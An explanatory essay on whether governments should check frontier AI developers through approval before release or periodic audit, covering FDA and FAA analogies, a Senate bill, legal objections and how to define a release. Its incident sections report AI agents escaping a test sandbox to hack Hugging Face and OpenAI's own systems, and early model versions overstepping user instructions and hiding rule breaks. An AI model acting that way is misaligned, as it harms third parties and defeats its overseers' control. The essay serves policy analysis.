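# Approval before release or periodic audit: how to check frontier AI developers

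## What is the choice between approval before release and periodic audit?

Governments have two main ways to check the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Under *approval before release*, also called sign-off or licensing, a company may not release a model until an authority has agreed. Under *periodic audit*, outsiders examine the company's models, practices and claims on a schedule, whether or not a release is near. Approval is familiar from medicine, where a firm can sell a drug only after proper testing, and audit is familiar from company accounts, which outside accountants check every year.

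*Frontier developers* are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. *Release* means making a model available to people outside the company that built it, whether to everyone or to selected customers. An audit is much stronger when the auditors have *investigative powers*, meaning legal authority to demand documents, data, model access and interviews whether or not the company agrees. In a *pre-release evaluation*, testers examine a model before release and report what they find. This is easy to confuse with approval because both happen just before launch, but an evaluation's result does not by itself stop the release.

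### How a frontier model comes to be

A developer first collects and cleans an enormous amount of text, images and other data. During pre-training, the model then learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is one reason there are so few frontier developers to check.

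Further training, or post-training, makes the raw model useful. Developers train it on examples of the work they want from it, and they use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications, so an outside tester who arrives early may test a version that the company never releases. Engineers also build the model into a system with a chat window, filters that block harmful requests, and software that lets it browse the web or use other tools.

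Developers usually use a model inside the company before any outsider sees it, which is called *internal deployment*. Staff may have it write code or run research. The company may then give chosen customers or testers limited access before releasing the model generally, through an app or a connection that lets other firms' software call it. Some developers instead publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download and run it, and nobody can recall the model after that.

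These stages overlap. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Frontier AI Regulation* that companies use models internally and test them on paid crowdworkers well before wide deployment, and that models can be stolen before release. After release, developers go on adjusting a model and connecting it to new tools, so a check on the day of release covers only the model as it stood that day. Users also find abilities that the developers missed. For instance, people discovered that language models solve problems better when asked to reason step by step. Years after OpenAI first deployed GPT-3, a user found an odd string of letters that made it malfunction.

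### The risks

Four severe risks drive most of the argument.

The first is biological and chemical weapons. A model might give a novice the knowledge to make one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule this out, though it is unclear how much the difficulty of getting and handling materials still holds novices back.

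The use of models in cyberattacks is better documented. Models can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them, and criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use them to do this. In one competition, an AI agent (a model set up to act on its own with tools) identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders want the same skill, so a high score on a hacking test is not enough to decide whether to release a model.

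Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The experts behind the report, whose evidence stops before December 2025, judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this. In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that one of its models had slipped out of control and hacked Hugging Face, a company that provides AI tools. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* quotes Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, calling the episode a "loss of control". One cyberattack falls far short of a lasting loss of control, but it makes the risk harder to dismiss as purely hypothetical.

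AI-accelerated AI research is the least familiar of the four. Developers use their models to write the code and run the experiments that produce the next models. If this speeds up research enough, capabilities could jump within months, and a company could have a model far more capable than anything it sells.

The risks of weapons and cyberattacks rise when outsiders get access to a model, so a check at release suits them fairly well, unless the model is stolen earlier. Loss of control and accelerated research can arise while the model is still in-house, so a check at release may come too late. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors also examine information security and social effects such as addiction to AI.

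### Three choices in one

"Approval or audit?" sounds like a single question. It bundles together three, and a government could answer each of them separately.

One part of the choice is the *trigger*, the event or date that makes a check due. A check triggered by a release can catch a new model before it spreads, but someone has to define what counts as a release, and the checkers are under pressure to finish quickly so the launch can go ahead. A quarterly or annual check avoids both problems, but a dangerous model may appear the week after the audit ends.

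Another is the *object*, which can be one model or the whole company. Anderljung and colleagues observe in a footnote that a government could license either the activity or the entity. Other industries do both. Drug regulators approve each product, whereas a European bank needs a licence to operate at all, and its supervisor can withdraw it. Brundage and colleagues argue for examining the company. In their view, risk comes from the way digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices interact, and even a model that outsiders never use can cause harm. A careful test of one model would miss much of this.

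Checks also differ in their *consequences*. An authority with a veto can stop a release, while one that can only impose penalties must wait until a developer has broken a rule. The prospect of a large fine may still keep developers from breaking it. The mildest consequence is a published finding, which has an effect only if customers, investors, insurers or legislators respond to it.

| Design | Trigger | Object | Consequence |
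|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Event: a developer wants to release a model | Usually one model | Veto: no release until the authority agrees |
| Pre-release evaluation | Event: a release is near | One model | A finding, public or private, which the developer may act on |
| Periodic audit | Date: for example, every quarter or every year | The whole company | A published finding, and a penalty where the law provides one |

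The rows show the usual combinations, but others are possible. A government could license companies instead of models and withdraw the licence after a bad audit, which would combine scheduled, company-wide audits with something close to a veto. Brundage and colleagues want periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring in between. They also grade audits by how much confidence the findings deserve.

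Separating the three resolves a fair amount of the dispute. Someone who dislikes letting an official veto a product may still accept tests before launch. Another person may think release is the wrong time for a check but still want somebody to have the power to halt a dangerous project.

### Who does the checking

Five bodies matter most, some as testers and some as advocates of a particular design.

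- **CAISI**, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US Commerce Department office that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers.
- **The UK AI Security Institute** is, in the AI Security Institute's own description, a research organisation within the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.
- **The EU AI Office** is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models.
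- **METR** is an American nonprofit that tests how much AI models can do on their own.
- **AVERI**, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage that promotes the auditing of frontier developers.

Of the five, only the EU AI Office can compel a developer to do anything. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent institute, NIST. But neither the companies nor the rest of the federal government have any legal duty to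 listen to it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The British institute also lacks direct regulatory powers. By November 2026 the US government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though the older name is still more familiar.

### How the question arose

The modern argument began with a request from industry. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate hearing that a US or global agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to revoke the licences, as The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) reported. The law firm Pillsbury reported that senators of both parties, including the Democrat Richard Durbin and the Republican Lindsey Graham, supported a new federal agency.

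Anderljung and colleagues published the detailed version later that year. The paper had 24 authors, some of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They saw three difficulties: dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to prevent the misuse of a model once it is in use, and capabilities spread quickly to people regulators cannot reach. They proposed that experts and governments write safety standards, that developers be required to register and report what they were doing, and that some mechanism make developers comply.

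They hesitated over this last part. They discussed voluntary certification, a supervisory authority with power to investigate and fine, and a licence. They thought a licence was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and warned that it could place an excessive burden on developers of 2023's models. Because models can be stolen or used internally, a licence to deploy might not be enough, so they also considered a licence for development, which would require a company to show good security and assess the risks before starting a new training run. They worried that rules would be fixed too early, that costs would favour large incumbents, and that the regulator would know less than the firms it regulates and end up serving them. They also listed company audits as a tool, so the paper gives only qualified support for relying on approval alone.

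Congress never created the licensing agency. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he emphasized innovation, and Fortune (2025) found his testimony "worlds away" from that of 2023. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues published the fullest case so far for auditing whole companies. Four people, including Brundage and Anderljung, co-wrote both that paper and the 2023 one. Approval before release came up again in May, when Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) noted reports that the Trump administration was considering "pre-clearance" of new models. Within weeks the government was holding back Anthropic and OpenAI models, although there was no licensing statute. In September the heads of several leading companies signed a voluntary White House accord that is closer to audit. It calls for internal monitoring teams, independent outside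 assessments and board committees to receive the results, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether the companies do this. A White House task force has 120 days to recommend what the federal government should do, and TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes existing disagreement about how far oversight should go.

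## How would approval before release work?

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a combination of two powers. The regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go on to the next stage, such as selling it. Without the power to require tests, the regulator would have no basis for its decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates new medicines this way, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does the same for new types of aircraft. Many rules only require testing. Under a 2023 executive order, since revoked, US developers of powerful models had to report certain test results to the government, but no official could refuse a release because of them.

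### From application to withdrawal

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) presents one of the most detailed proposals for approving AI models before release, adapting the FAA's procedure to an imaginary Federal AI Administration. The procedure would apply to any model that a developer plans to train with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold that no known model had passed in 2024.

The developer has to apply before training begins. The application describes the model's design and data, the training timetable, the abilities the developer expects at several points during training, the safety measures, and the security of the data centres. A board of officials and independent experts checks all this before it lets training start. Salvador requires approval this early because of the risk of theft.

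During training, the developer tests saved copies of the unfinished model and compares the results with its forecasts. If the model is far more capable than forecast, the board can demand tighter security or pause the training. This gives the developer a reason to forecast honestly, since it would pay for security it doesn't need if it guessed too high and might face a pause if it guessed too low.

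Meanwhile, the regulator draws up the standard, a list of requirements that the model must meet. Aviation requirements are very exact. For instance, a two-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% once it is 400 feet above the runway. Unusual designs get extra requirements, and the Airbus A380 had 32. Salvador offers no such list for AI and considers writing one among the hardest problems in the scheme.

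After training, the developer runs the agreed tests and uses the results to argue that the model meets each requirement. The regulator has full access to the model. It repeats a sample of the tests, preferably without telling the developer which ones, and may add some of its own.

If a regulator finds that a model falls short, the developer can offer more evidence, change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask to release it in a more restricted setting. An approval states where and how the developer may deploy the model, and any other deployment is illegal. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a similar process, in which regulators could insist on further tests, stronger safeguards or more training. Belfield would also let only companies that comply build up large stocks of advanced chips, which would give the government leverage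 over a developer long before there is a model to inspect.

After approval, the regulator in Salvador's scheme keeps inspecting the developer, collects incident reports and has the model tested again as new techniques appear. It can then fine the company, or suspend or revoke the approval. The record in medicine suggests that conditions are easier to attach to an approval than to enforce. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research.

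Salvador argues that a regulator that can order recalls is in effect an approval regulator, because a company is unlikely to release a product that the regulator is about to withdraw. This claim is too strong for AI, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published.

### Who has to prove what

The developer carries the burden of proof throughout. The regulator does not have to show that a model is dangerous, and if the evidence is inconclusive, the developer cannot release it. In an ordinary prosecution or lawsuit, by contrast, the product stays on sale until somebody proves that it did harm or broke a rule.

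American drug law moved from inspection after sale to approval before sale over half a century. A 1906 law let the government inspect and remove medicines only once they were on the market. In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of an antibacterial drug after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. From 1938 companies had to submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug, and the FDA had 60 days to refuse. In 1962 Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and required companies to prove that the drug works.

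Any approval law for AI would have to specify whether the regulator's silence counts as consent or refusal when a deadline expires. If it counts as consent, much of the burden passes back to the regulator, and an understaffed one will let products through by default. If it counts as refusal, a slow or hostile regulator can block a product without giving a reason.

A veto also changes what companies do years before they apply. According to Carpenter and Ezell, regulators usually want more evidence of safety than a company would want for itself, so the company runs more tests than it otherwise would and runs them the way the regulator prefers. Most of the cost of approval comes from these tests rather than from the decision itself.

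The other reason is that a company will need the regulator's approval again. Drug companies earn more from new products than from old ones, so even a rich firm depends on future approvals. A good reputation with the regulator makes approval more likely and faster. Salvador expects this to help an AI regulator too, which seems right, since frontier developers also depend on their newest models. While a fine punishes only one offence, a developer that deceives a licensing authority puts its next several products at risk.

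### A bill with half a gate

In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the US Senate. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reported that the bill would prohibit deployment until a model met the bill's safety criteria. The bill is weaker than Nextgov reported because it contains no safety criteria.

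The bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as code, training data and weights. A developer that did not comply could not give anyone outside the company access to the model, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. After testing, the department would send the developer a report on the risks it had found, but the bill does not let officials block a release because of those findings.

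The bill would make testing compulsory and ban release if a company did not cooperate, but a company that cooperated fully could release its model even if it failed every test. Officials might still delay a release by asking for more material, though that would be an awkward substitute for a power to refuse. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including any licensing requirements. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. In February 2026 the bill was still a proposal in the U.S. Senate.

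### When is a review worth the delay?

Reviews take time, and delay has a price. Customers wait for something useful, the developer loses sales, and a competitor may get ahead. A simple inequality helps to compare this with the benefit. A review is worth its delay when

q × s × H > D

Here q is the chance that the model is unacceptably dangerous, s is the chance that the review catches the danger if it is there, H is the harm averted by catching it, and D is the loss caused by the delay.

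Suppose that one model in 100 is unacceptably dangerous, that catching such a model averts $100 billion of harm, and that the delay costs $200 million. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Without review, the expected harm per model is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. The share of that harm that review removes depends entirely on s.

| Chance of catching the danger (s) | Expected harm averted (q × s × H) | Compared with a delay costing $200 million |
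|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 million | Not worth it |
| 20% | $200 million | Breaks even |
| 50% | $500 million | Worth it |
| 90% | $900 million | Worth it |

Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore still disagree about approval, because one thinks the tests would find the problem and the other does not. Tests can miss abilities, and a model may behave differently during testing, so we can't assume that s is high.

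The same calculation helps decide how long a review should last. With these figures, each percentage point of s, the chance of catching a danger, is worth $10 million. If a week's delay costs $50 million, another week of testing is worthwhile only if it raises that chance by at least five points. The first weeks may well do so, but the tenth probably won't unless the testers have a new method to try.

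False alarms weaken the case for review. If the regulator wrongly blocks 5% of acceptable models, and each mistake costs $4 billion, the expected cost rises by about $198 million. The review must then catch about 40% of dangerous models to break even, twice the share needed without false alarms.

Deterrence works in the other direction, because the prospect of a veto can make developers fix problems before they submit a model. Suppose this reduces the share of submitted models that are dangerous from one in 100 to one in 500. A review that catches half of the remaining dangerous models would avert $100 million of expected harm per submitted model, which is less than its $200 million cost. But the deterrence would avert another $800 million per model, and that benefit might not last if the review ended. The number of models a regulator has refused is therefore a poor measure of its value.

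This calculation is least helpful when H is enormous. If the harm is $10 trillion, a review that catches one dangerous model in 500 breaks even, and almost any delay seems justified. Carpenter and Ezell warn against this reasoning. They argue that being able to imagine the end of the world does not by itself justify the strictest possible rule, and that a regulator should also consider how people would respond to a danger as it developed.

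### How far do drugs and aircraft resemble AI?

Salvador chose aviation as a model partly for its safety record. By Salvador's count, US commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. The stages of development are also fairly similar. Engineers design an aircraft, build an expensive prototype, test it and then sell it, and AI developers do much the same. But certification is only one of the reasons flying is safe, and it works under conditions that AI may not meet.

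An AI model keeps changing after release, so someone has to decide when it has become a new product that needs a new approval. Drug regulators don't have this problem, because a molecule stays the same after approval. Carpenter and Ezell add that evidence about one version of a model may not apply to another, so a regulator cannot pool results the way the FDA does with evidence from different patients.

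The threshold of 10^26 operations is meant to determine which models are covered, but it will become less useful over time. As methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same level of ability, and computing power itself gets cheaper. Salvador cites an estimate that a model with the abilities implied by the threshold, which cost over $150 million to train in 2024, would cost $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. A regulator that keeps the threshold will miss dangerous models trained more efficiently, but one that lowers it may have to supervise many small firms. The Senate bill would make adjustment slower, since any new definition would need a joint resolution of Congress.

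Drug regulators also know roughly what might go wrong. They have studied liver damage for decades, can measure it, and can estimate how often it will happen from trials on thousands of people. The worst harms from AI have no such history. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty for cases where people can list the possible outcomes but cannot give odds for them. Carpenter and Ezell think AI may be worse, because nobody can complete the list. Testers tend to look for dangers somebody has already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI safety tests with the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices.

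Carpenter and Ezell regard this mismatch and the difficulty of enforcement as the greatest obstacle, but they do not conclude that approval is impossible. The FDA's system developed over most of a century, alongside statistics and pharmacology. Regulators could start with lighter rules, such as compulsory reporting, and learn from them. Carpenter and Ezell admit that a catastrophe might happen before regulators have learned enough.

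The Boeing 737 MAX shows that approval before release can fail even when the product is familiar and the regulator experienced. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases flight-control software acted on a faulty sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA had certified the aircraft, and grounded it only after the second crash. The agency lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf, and Boeing knew more about the software than the officials did. Salvador recounts that Boeing also persuaded the FAA in 2014 to waive a requirement on crew alerts, and concealed what it knew about unsafe systems. In 2021 the company agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a charge of fraud.

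Delegation reduces s in the inequality while the public still believes s is high. An AI regulator would face strong pressure to delegate. The FAA's certification service has more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts, but only about 5% of people with AI doctorates work in government. One of Salvador's answers to the shortage of government experts is to let trusted developers do much of the work, which would recreate the weakness that Boeing exploited. The secret repeat tests and protection for whistleblowers would help. Volkswagen had fitted 11 million cars with devices that cut emissions only during laboratory tests, and regulators got the explanation from an employee who defied his supervisors.

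### Objections and replies

Many critics' main fear is that approval would slow innovation. They usually cite nuclear power in the United States, though Salvador notes that regulation may not be the only cause of its decline. Defenders can point out that regulators get faster with practice. The FDA's median review time for a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, even though it was approving more drugs. AI tests also take less time than clinical trials, and Salvador would save more time by agreeing the requirements during training and reviewing results as they arrive. But 11 months would still be far too long in a field where, by Salvador's estimate, no developer's lead lasts more than a year, and Salvador doesn't solve this problem. An approval system for AI would have to be several times faster than the FDA, and testing less to save time would lower s.

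A related worry is that approval would protect the largest companies. They can afford the paperwork and lobby for rules that suit them, and regulators tend to approve familiar applicants more quickly. Salvador replies that a high threshold leaves small firms alone and that the government could subsidise new entrants. This is a good answer while the cost of training keeps small firms out anyway, but it gets weaker as models above the threshold become cheaper to train. Carpenter and Ezell also raise the possibility that approval works best in an industry with only a few firms, because a regulator can monitor them all. If so, the concentration that critics fear may help make the system workable.

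The power to veto a release also gives officials political leverage. A company that needs their approval for its next model has a reason to be careful about safety, but it could equally become careful not to criticise the president or refuse a government contract. The danger is greatest when officials can decide without stating a standard, as they could when the US government held back models in 2026. Supporters of licensing would answer that a proper statute can limit this power by requiring published criteria, fixed deadlines, written reasons, independent experts on the board and a right of appeal. But those protections depend on fairly precise criteria, and Salvador suggests that early standards for AI may have to rely on broad principles because regulators don't yet know enough to write exact rules. Broad principles would leave officials more room to favour or punish particular companies.

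Approval before release also faces a constitutional objection in the United States. Courts are deeply suspicious of *prior restraint*, in which the government stops people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. If a model counts as speech, a rule against releasing it without permission closely resembles prior restraint.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that an approval requirement would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. The First Amendment likely protects training algorithms, because people write them and discuss them with one another. The case for protecting weights is weaker, because they are instructions to a machine and no one reads them to learn what somebody thinks. The closest precedent is *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about a researcher who needed a government licence to publish encryption software. The courts sided with the researcher,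 but on Mark and Scher's reading the appeal court did not extend protection to code that only a machine reads. The question is still open because the case never reached the Supreme Court. Even if weights do count as speech, Mark and Scher expect judges to accept a licensing procedure with enough legal safeguards for developers who are refused approval. A ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend in court.

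Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, also finds the status of weights unclear, and recommends building speech protections into any licensing system regardless. That is prudent, but it could change how approval works. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court put the burden of proof on the censor and required a prompt court decision. It has since set looser requirements for licensing schemes that do not depend on content. If judges applied the stricter *Freedman* rule to AI models, the government would have to prove that a model was too dangerous to release, instead of the developer having to prove that it was safe enough, which is a defining feature of approval before release.

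Mark and Scher expect more trouble from ordinary administrative law. Congress would first have to pass a statute, because courts no longer let agencies claim powers this broad without clear authority. The agency would then have to write its rules through procedures that may be too slow to keep up with the technology.

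## What counts as a release, and can an outsider see one?

An agency that approves AI models before release has to define "release" as a discrete event, so that everyone can tell whether it has happened. The event has to come before the danger. Someone outside the company also has to be able to verify it; otherwise the rule binds only the developers who report themselves. The first sale of a new medicine meets these conditions well enough. The release of an AI model sometimes does too, but developers also do a great deal with their models before release, after it, or without ever releasing them.

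### Why release is the usual trigger

Outsiders can see a release. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) criticise rules that depend on release, but they accept that a model on the market is far more visible than one inside a company. Users report problems, researchers and competitors examine the model, and journalists write about it. A developer can't sell a model to millions of people in secret, so a regulator doesn't need inspectors to notice an unapproved release.

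Developers also already organize their testing around releases. They finish a version, test it, publish a *system card* (a document reporting the model's tests, abilities and safeguards) and launch it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) that developers freeze the model's weights before the final tests, so the results describe the model customers will get and stay valid until the next update.

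The best argument for checking a model at release is that the check comes before outsiders can misuse it. A company can vet its employees and log what they do, but it knows very little about millions of customers. A check at release can also affect how widely the company offers each ability. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly but would at first limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

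### Use inside the company

Developers can use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts this period at about six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 and at least six weeks for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. For GPT-5, it reports only that outside testers had access for three weeks before launch, and OpenAI may have used the model internally for longer.

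The internal version of a model can be riskier than the one customers eventually get. According to Kwon and Casper, staff often use "helpful-only" versions, trained to comply with any request. They may also let a model change the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do. Delaney and colleagues worry about models that misbehave on their own and about employees who misuse or steal them. Either could sabotage the training of later models, and the damage could build up with each generation.

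Some models are used only inside the company that developed them. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than its best released model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. A rule tied to release would not apply to Model 2, however capable it was, and might encourage companies to keep similar models in-house. Delaney and colleagues expect developers to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because competitors would benefit too. The cost of getting approval would give developers another reason not to release them.

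Unreleased models can also produce knowledge that affects everyone, and release rules don't cover the research that produces it. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat to the public and had already told the US government. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend this research.

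### The Hugging Face incident

The clearest case of harm from internal use is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack by having AI agents break into pieces of software and retrieve hidden answers. It intended to keep the agents off the internet, but they got online and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the solutions to the test.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data. They then turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a group of research computers. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had already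 documented 44 other incidents in which developers' agents acted against their users' intentions.

Most of the activity came from a research prototype "never intended for public release" (OpenAI, 2026), so approval before release would not have covered it. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, also took part, but OpenAI had reduced the model's usual refusals for the test. A regulator that had approved the released version would have learned little about how the modified one would behave.

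OpenAI itself was slow to find out. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents getting onto the internet without permission, but the people who led the response to a security problem in early July did not realise how serious this was. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm three days later, and on 20 July the company connected the alarm to the break-in. A regulator relying on OpenAI to report what its models were doing would have known nothing until then.

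OpenAI runs tests like the one in this incident to learn what its models can do and which safeguards they need before release. An approval law that required such tests would lead developers to run more of them, often with the safeguards off, so it would also have to set rules for running them safely.

### Partners, pilots and previews

Many people outside a company may use a model before the public can, including contractors, outside evaluators, pilot customers and selected partners. A rule has to specify whose access counts as a release.

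If any outside access counts as a release, a developer needs approval before giving the model to an independent tester, even though the regulator may need the tester's results to decide whether to approve it. Exempting testing would avoid this problem, but a company could then describe its pilot customers as testers. If only general availability counts, a company could sell a model to hundreds of large corporations without approval.

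Labels such as "preview" and "experimental" make this worse. Customers may take them as a warning to expect faults, but a regulator can't learn from them how many people have access or what the model will do for those people. If a rule exempted experimental models, developers would soon label most new models experimental. It would be better to ignore the label and ask who has access, for what purpose, and with which safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes the related point that gradual release, limited access and access through the developer's own servers may suit different levels of risk. With Astra, ordinary customers and trusted testers would use the same model with different abilities available to them, so an approval would have to specify the version as well as the model.

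### Claude Mythos Preview, date by date

Anthropic's Mythos Preview went through nearly all of these stages in 2026. The table compares a rule that covers any outside access with one that covers only general release.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Would a rule on any outside access apply? | Would a rule on general release apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic opened an early version to its staff | No | No |
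| Before 7 April | Some outside pilot users received early versions | Yes, unless it exempted pilots | No |
| 7 April | Anthropic announced the model and offered it to selected partners | Yes | No |
| 28 May | Anthropic said it would widely release models of similar ability within weeks | Only if it required an application in advance | Only if it required an application in advance |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a new model of the same class, for general use | Yes | Yes |

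Before the first of these dates, Anthropic saw signs during training that the model would be unusually capable. For the first time, it held a model back from wide internal use for a 24-hour review. Specialists ran about a dozen sets of tests, found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing harmful goals of its own, and recommended going ahead.

The review missed the worst behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a few dozen significant incidents in the weeks that followed. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one test job, it shut down similar jobs belonging to everyone else. Another version published internal technical material against the user's wishes. In rare cases, early versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Anthropic had not realised how much risk these versions posed when it first gave them to staff. It changed the training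 in response and says the final model behaves much better.

A check on 7 April would therefore have examined a safer model than the one staff had been using for six weeks. NDTV, citing Axios, reported that Anthropic had privately warned officials about Mythos before releasing it, so the government had some knowledge of the model during that time. But the warning was voluntary, and another company might not give one.

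On 7 April, Anthropic gave a handful of large technology and Wall Street companies access to Mythos Preview under a programme called Project Glasswing, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). The definition of release matters most in this case, because a rule limited to general release would never have required approval for a model that Anthropic did not plan to sell to everyone. Anthropic says that its own safety policy did not require it to limit access.

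Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that by 28 May Anthropic thought better safeguards would soon allow a wide release of models as capable as Mythos. Fable 5 followed on 9 June, 15 weeks after staff began using Mythos Preview. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model. The US government made the company withdraw both within days.

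Fixed reporting dates alone would not have solved the problem. Anthropic publishes *risk reports*, periodic accounts of the risks from its models. The most capable model covered in its February report was Claude Opus 4.6, although Mythos Preview went into internal use that month. Anthropic's policy also requires the company to update its analysis when it releases a "significantly more capable" model, but this extra check still depended on a release.

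### Changes after release

Few people would want a new approval for every small correction to a released model. A rule could cover only "material" changes, but small changes can add up. Suppose a rise of more than 10% in some test score requires a new check, and a developer makes ten updates that each raise the score by 5%. No single update requires a check, yet together they raise the score by 63%. Comparing each version with the last one the regulator examined would solve this, because the second update would already require a check. The regulator would still need a score for every update, including those the developer considers trivial.

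A model can also become more capable without any change to its weights, if users connect it to new tools or let it work on a problem for longer. In outside tests of Mythos Preview's hacking ability, the model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process and produce. Anthropic expects that it would have done better with a higher limit, so the results show only the minimum it can do. In the Hugging Face incident, too, most of the trouble came from agents that used an extraordinary amount of computing to reason about their tasks. An approval could limit how long a model may run on the developer's own servers, but foreseeing every tool that customers might connect would be much harder.

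*Continual learning*, in which a model keeps changing its own weights as it works, would make the problem worse. Today's models don't learn permanently from their conversations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses suspicious requests. Users often object that they are security professionals, and most of them are telling the truth. The assistant gradually learns to give way when they do. After six months it refuses far less than it did in its safety tests, although no one has attacked it and the developer has not issued a new version.

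A model's safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so learning something new can overwrite earlier training, including safety training. Researchers call this "catastrophic forgetting", and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes it as a major reason why developers have struggled to build continual learning. The Oxford Martin initiative suggests requiring a new test whenever a model has changed by a set amount from the version that evaluators examined, logging what the model learns, and keeping safety behaviour in a separate, stable part of the model. It concedes that none of these ideas is fully developed.

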